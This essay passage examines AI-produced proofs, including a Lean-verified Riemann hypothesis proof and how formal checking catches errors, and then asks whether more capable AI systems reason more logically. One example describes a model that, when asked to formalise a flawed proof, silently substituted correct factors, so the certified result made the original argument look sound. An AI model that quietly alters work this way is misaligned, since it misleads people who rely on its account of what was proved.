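The archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones). If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be 44%. If the chance were one in ten thousand, about 82 would be wrong. Some of those errors would be harmless or easy to repair, but nobody could find them by reading. Claude's prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge, quoted in TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

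Lean therefore probably did more than certify a finished argument. If agents check each lemma as they write it, later agents can build on it safely. The Fermat agents worked much like this, and the Riemann proof presumably required it too. In a proof of this length, a checker catches errors along the way, as voting did in the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, and it also catches errors that a model would make every time. But no public record shows how much of the argument Claude first worked out in prose.

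Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them for this one within a day:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what it should? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
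| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared them and found a match |
| Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independent checkers accepted it, including con-leche |

The first answer is especially reassuring because people had written the statement before this proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how the statement was added to the library. The checks were also fairly quick. One independent checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

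Mathematicians were certain of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before anyone could explain the whole proof. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had understood them, and puts this one last. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with three AI models. As of 22 November, the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

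### Errors that checking catches

Language models make reasoning errors, so their proofs need checking. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none had come with Lean code. Lean would have rejected the error if it made a proof step invalid, but could have missed a wrong sign in a definition.

Clear cases of Lean catching an error in a major AI proof are hard to find, perhaps because models repair the errors as they go. Bastounis and colleagues show such a repair in a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean then certified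 the theorem, so someone who looked only at that result would have thought the original argument was sound.

Models also find errors without Lean. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. An informal check like this can show that a proof is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that a proof is right.

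Mathematicians who are not specialists in formal verification can now formally check their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for doing this with a subscription to a leading model.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Some famous AI results are counterexamples. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, is a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. It had been open for 87 years when Alpöge announced, in the summer of 2026, that Fable, one of Anthropic's models, had refuted it with a counterexample. A computer can often confirm a counterexample by routine calculation, even though finding it may be very hard. If most AI results were counterexamples, they might come more from trying huge numbers of cases than from reasoning.

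The best-known results in number theory don't fit this idea. The Riemann and quasi-Riemann hypotheses are claims about all of the zeta function's infinitely many zeros, so no list of examples could prove them. But these are only the most prominent results, and they don't show what share of all AI results are counterexamples.

The distinction is also less clear-cut than it looks. A proof that a fluid can blow up refutes the idea that flows always stay smooth, but it requires a long argument as well as a clever construction.

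### Whether a new proof is out of distribution

A model's training data can't have included the solution to an open problem, but it might have included all the parts. The quasi-Riemann proof uses techniques from Alexander Dunn, who told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The zeta-function result also combined work from existing papers.

These proofs combine familiar parts in new ways, so they are out of distribution in the compositional sense that SCAN and COGS tested. They are far harder to produce than the correct response to a SCAN command such as "jump twice", because a mathematician has to work out which of many thousands of known results might fit together, and often has to adapt them first.

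Many of these results may recombine known ideas without inventing new concepts, but the boundary between the two is hard to draw in advance. Mathematicians had long expected that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, and they learned otherwise only when they saw the proof. The theta lifts in the Riemann proof were well known, but using a long chain of them to replace Stepanov's repeated zeros was new. A standard that counts this as mere recombination would also count much of the best human mathematics.

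Another objection is that people had already found the right approach. One reader commented under Fortnow's post that the hardest part of research is knowing which approach to try, and that a promising one existed for Navier–Stokes but not for the computer science problem P versus NP. The Riemann proof partly supports this objection, since Alpöge steered Claude towards a suitable analogy. But in the zeta-function run, Claude chose the approach itself, with little more than encouragement from a non-mathematician.

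Solving open problems also doesn't show that a model solves them reliably, because a list of solved problems leaves out failures such as Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gives a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them will include at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and a checker can pick it out. The model is unreliable alone but very reliable with the checker. This is a strong argument for using symbolic tools outside the network, but it gives no reason to build symbols into the network itself.

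### Fields without a proof checker

Most subjects have nothing like Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, although developers were training models for both. One would expect this order if progress is fastest where success is easy to measure.

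Mathematics offers some evidence for that view. Lean can't check whether a proof is clear, and AI-written proofs are often very unclear. In August 2026, Alpöge announced a proof about whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a certain kind of geometry. Claude wrote it up in almost 100 pages, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by the Simons Foundation, notes that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

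However, the Olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs without a checker, and readers used AI to find problems in Masullo's draft without one too, so some of the skill clearly lies in the network itself. That skill may carry over best to subjects such as programming, where a test can quickly show that an answer is wrong. A clinical trial can also settle whether a drug works, but it takes years, so a model can't practise on millions of them as AlphaProof did on statements in Lean.

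## 1985 to 2026: whether more capable systems become more logical

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI system can build an argument from hundreds of thousands of smaller results that all pass a formal check. Some people expect, more broadly, that any sufficiently capable mind will come to think logically, whatever its makers built in. They may mean any of three things.

The weakest of the three claims, the ability claim, is that capable systems can follow logic when a task demands it. The consistency claim is that their beliefs and choices contradict each other less as they improve. The habit claim is that logic becomes their general way of thinking, even when nobody asks for it.

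The mathematical results of 2026 settle the ability claim for the strongest systems, at least when they have tools. They are weak evidence for the other two claims, because a person can prove theorems and still hold contradictory political opinions.

### Minsky's aliens

Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people could probably converse with aliens because all problem solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials. He gave two reasons to expect aliens to think similarly to people.

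Minsky gives economy as one reason every intelligence would develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that remembered whole scenes would never see the same scene twice and could not learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can apply what it learned about an object in one scene to the next. Minsky thinks a mind also needs to treat a whole thought as a single part of another thought, as people do with clauses inside sentences.

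The other reason is that some ideas have no close alternatives. Minsky and a student, Daniel Bobrow, ran through the simplest possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in the sense that they kept making a string of symbols one longer. Any other way of counting would be much more complicated, so a mind that tries simple ideas first would find ordinary counting long before the alternative.

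Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must equal 0. It follows that 4 + 5 must equal 3, and numbers that behave this way are no use for keeping track of things.

Minsky calls these arguments "very weak" and concedes that they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's development. Their assumption that a mind tries simple ideas first is doubtful for neural networks, because training adjusts billions of weights at once rather than trying programs from shortest to longest. Minsky argues that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to arithmetic or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". A network with billions of weights has room for the complicated kind, and a language model that adds small numbers using hundreds of neurons that respond to ranges and remainders looks rather like an example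 of it.

The argument gives a good reason to expect capable systems to discover arithmetic in some form, but a much weaker reason to expect them to think logically about everything else.

### Omohundro on pressure towards rationality

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will try to approximate rational economic behaviour, whatever their design. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep driving in circles. If each trip costs $100, they will lose $300 on every circuit, even though each trip looks like an improvement.

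Other agents can exploit such preferences by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that cannot be exploited this way must behave as if it assigned a numerical value to every outcome and a probability to every event, and chose the action with the highest average value.

Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the irrationalities they have found, but Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for every weakness in its own design, because any of them might harm it later. However, the AI has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

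This argument supports the consistency claim but not the habit claim, because "as if" describes what an agent chooses, not how it decides. An agent could have perfectly consistent preferences without deriving anything from explicit rules. The pressure to be consistent also depends on something penalising inconsistency. A chatbot that recommends Memphis over New York to one user and the reverse to another may never be penalised, and its developers will correct the problem only if they notice and care.

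### Compression and converging representations

The argument from compression starts from the fact that a short rule can replace a long list. A table of answers to the million possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would take about 11 million bits. A program that adds column by column takes a few thousand bits and also works for longer numbers. If learning favours compact descriptions, it should favour general rules, and should do so more strongly the more a system has to learn.

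How much a network needs to learn a rule instead of memorising answers depends on its capacity. A network with a billion weights could store the whole addition table for small numbers in less than a thousandth of its memory. A table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, so a network has to learn a rule if its training requires it to add numbers that long. Training also has to favour compact solutions. The small transformer that learned to add on a clock dropped its memorised answers because weight decay penalised them. When Li and Webb trained networks on a vocabulary of 50 words, the largest relied on a shortcut for much longer than the smallest. Greater size alone can therefore make a network slower to find a general rule, though more varied data tends to speed this up.

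*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues for a different kind of convergence, in which networks trained on different data, including images and text, are coming to represent the world in the same way because their data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this on captioned pictures by comparing which pictures a vision network placed close together with which captions a language model placed close together. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

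Even perfect agreement about which things are similar would not show that two networks reason alike. Two people can both think of roses as similar to tulips and unlike trucks, even if only one of them can spot a fallacy in an argument about roses. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites this work alongside evidence that the errors of more capable models are also becoming more alike, so models may be converging partly on the same mistakes.

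### Why a capable system might stay illogical

Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. Suppose a system has 100 beliefs, each of which could be true or false, and a set of rules linking them. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to see whether any satisfies every rule would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion combinations per second. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more beliefs in the same time. Solvers avoid most of this work when a problem has a helpful structure, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most theorists think there isn't one.

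A system with limited time therefore does better by using rules of thumb for most purposes and reasoning carefully only where it matters. This is a strong objection to the idea that capable systems end up perfectly consistent, and Omohundro already concedes much of it in his qualification about limited resources. But a system can still become steadily more consistent without ever becoming perfectly consistent.

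Training is another reason to doubt that more capable systems become more logical, because it rewards logical reasoning only where that improves performance on the training tasks. A language model first learns to predict what people write, and people mostly write conclusions they believe. A model that assigns higher probability to plausible conclusions will therefore predict text better than one whose predictions are based only on whether a conclusion follows. Further training on mathematics and code rewards valid reasoning, since invalid steps tend to lead to wrong answers. This suggests that models will be most logical in areas where developers can check their answers, and closer to ordinary human judgement elsewhere.

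In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that capability can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices. They expect AI systems to be "strange", combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle.

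A mistake that seems strange to people may not be random. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss photographs that researchers altered imperceptibly to make an image classifier mislabel them. Later research found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people find it hard to reason about abstract propositions.

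On this view, a system can make an absurd error and still have general intelligence, and excellent performance on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability. For example, a system that proves theorems might still fall for a simple fallacy. The view is a useful warning against the habit claim, but it is compatible with almost any pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It therefore gives no basis for predicting how logical future systems will be, and only tests can provide one.

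### Roses and flowers

The argument "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but many people accept it because they know that roses are flowers. The premises establish only that flowers and roses both need water, which leaves open whether roses are flowers. Dogs need water too, so an argument of the same form would lead to the conclusion that dogs are flowers.

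Psychologists call this tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion *belief bias*. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from short arguments. The table shows how often participants said yes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in both columns, so they were sensitive to logic. But on average, validity changed the acceptance rate by 32 percentage points, while believability changed it by 47.

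In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and several language models three kinds of logic problem, including syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises. People and models showed the same bias, answering more accurately when the content supported the right answer.

The models resembled people less on the Wason task, in which one chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. For example, if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards read "beer", "cola", "16" and "25", one should turn over "beer" and "16". People often fail when the problem uses arbitrary letters and numbers instead. The large models did much better than people on this task and made different kinds of mistake.

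*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape et al., 2024) found that, within Google's PaLM 2 family, larger models were more logical than both smaller models and people. But even the largest made systematic errors. Their answers depended on the order of the terms, which has no bearing on validity, and they confidently drew wrong conclusions from certain syllogisms that also mislead people.

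This directly supports the ability claim and shows that models trained on human writing can become more logical than the people who wrote it. The remaining errors count against the habit claim, because a reasoner that worked purely by form would treat arguments about roses and dogs alike.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) traced belief bias to the models' internal activity in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. In a model's vectors, the direction that separated valid arguments from invalid ones was similar to the direction that separated plausible statements from implausible ones. Pushing a model's activity along the plausibility direction changed its judgements of validity. Models in which the two directions matched more closely had stronger belief bias. When the researchers separated the directions, the bias shrank and accuracy rose. So these models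 represented validity, but not independently of content. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that Llama's symbol-like heads still carried traces of the particular words.

All three model studies predate the reasoning models of late 2026. A model that tests an argument by substituting "dogs" for "roses" would avoid the fallacy even if its first answer were biased. The bias may well persist mainly in quick answers, as it seems to in people.

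### Practising logic without content

If logic is a general way of thinking, practice on meaningless logic problems should help with meaningful ones. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two models with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of problem that involve no knowledge of the world:

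- Deduction: find truth values that satisfy a set of formulas. Given "A or B", "not A or C" and "not C", C must be false, so A is false and B is true.
- Induction: continue a sequence of numbers.
- Abduction: start from a goal and work backwards to the facts that would make it true.

Smaller models learned from solutions written by larger "teacher" models. The researchers then tested the smaller models on detective puzzles, everyday explanations, logic problems in ordinary language, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

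Accuracy on these realistic tasks rose by up to 14.6 percentage points, and the kind of reasoning the models were trained in hardly mattered. The best average after training in deduction was 70.1% for Qwen and 58.7% for Llama, slightly above induction (69.5% and 57.6%) and abduction (69.3% and 56.8%). Differences were clearer on the symbolic problems, where training in deduction often improved induction and abduction, while training in abduction seldom improved the other two skills.

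The result gives some support to the habit claim, because a skill learned on bare symbols carried over to problems about people and events. It is less clear that the skill was logic. Both of the best averages came from training on solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B, which got 33% of the deduction test problems right, compared with 82% for the other teacher, Qwen3-30B. The researchers discarded very short solutions but did not check whether the rest were correct, so most of the deductions in the most helpful solutions were probably wrong. The models may have learned useful habits, such as listing the possibilities and working through them in order, rather than valid inference.

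### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues directly studied whether AI systems fail by reliably pursuing the wrong thing or by being an inconsistent "hot mess". They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into bias and variance. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is the error from its answers differing between attempts. If the right answer is A, a model that always chooses B has only bias, while one that switches among B, C and D has a lot of variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error.

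They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

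Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster with size than their variance, as if they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

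These findings seem to contradict the consistency claim, but the measure is a share, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Take these invented figures:

| | Bias part | Variance part | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Large model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Large model, average of ten attempts | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 13% |

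The large model is more incoherent by this measure, although its answers vary much less than the small model's. The study shows that capable models' remaining errors on hard problems are increasingly slips rather than settled mistakes. That is fairly good news for reliability, because voting and checking remove slips. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. They caution that a system acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

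The study also leaves part of the consistency claim untested, because it measures whether a model repeats its answers, not whether those answers fit together. A model that accepts the argument about roses every time and rejects the one about dogs every time has no variance, yet its two judgements conflict.

Hägele and colleagues give a reason not to expect Omohundro's pressure to work by itself. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states as it writes, and almost none of the paths it could take amount to steadily pursuing a fixed goal. Developers would have to train this property into the model, like any other. This seems right, but the weight settings that let a network add numbers are also extremely rare, and training still finds them. The outcome depends mainly on how hard developers try, and they have strong commercial reasons to want agents that keep working towards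 a goal for days.

### Answers without written steps

Models do most of their careful reasoning in writing. If a model reasons logically only when it writes, its logic depends heavily on external symbols, and the habit claim is true of the network together with its written notes, not of the network alone.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested what networks can do without writing out intermediate steps. A prompt might give the birth years of Ann (1987), Carl and Eve, then state that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, Dan in the same year as Carl, and Fay in the same year as Eve. To complete "Bob was born in the year of", the model must get from Bob to Ann and from Ann to 1987 before it writes the next token.

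Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one or two trillion tokens of text. None reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. The largest transformers scored about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yet the same transformers scored over 60% on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions.

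The models were small and were tested before any training in reasoning, so the result does not establish a limit on current leading systems. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may learn to make two such steps, but would presumably then fail at three. The architecture is unlikely to be the cause, since the largest models had 32 layers and the task needs only two lookups in sequence. Ordinary text may provide too little incentive in training for a network to learn this. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training instead of saving them for the end.

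Networks do better when they can use facts from their training. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represents Texas before it answers "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in the model's activity, it answered "Sacramento". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such research, describes transformers as performing a kind of internal chain of thought, with different layers handling different steps.

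However, the steps don't always happen in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that models can recall the knowledge for a later step directly, which it compares to intuition. Given Dallas, for example, a model could retrieve "Austin" before it has identified Texas. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that on simple tasks a model may have a rough gist before it writes its first step. Such associations help with cities and states, which often occur together in text, but not with Bob and Ann, whose connection exists only in the prompt. Defenders of symbols say that variables are needed for cases like this.

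The strongest models are harder to assess because they can still write out their reasoning when the reasoning setting is switched off. In the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none", twice its score at "low". But according to ARC Prize, that run cost $49,791, compared with $26,098 at maximum effort, so the model was hardly doing less work. Some of its reasoning may have gone into the notes it could still write between moves.
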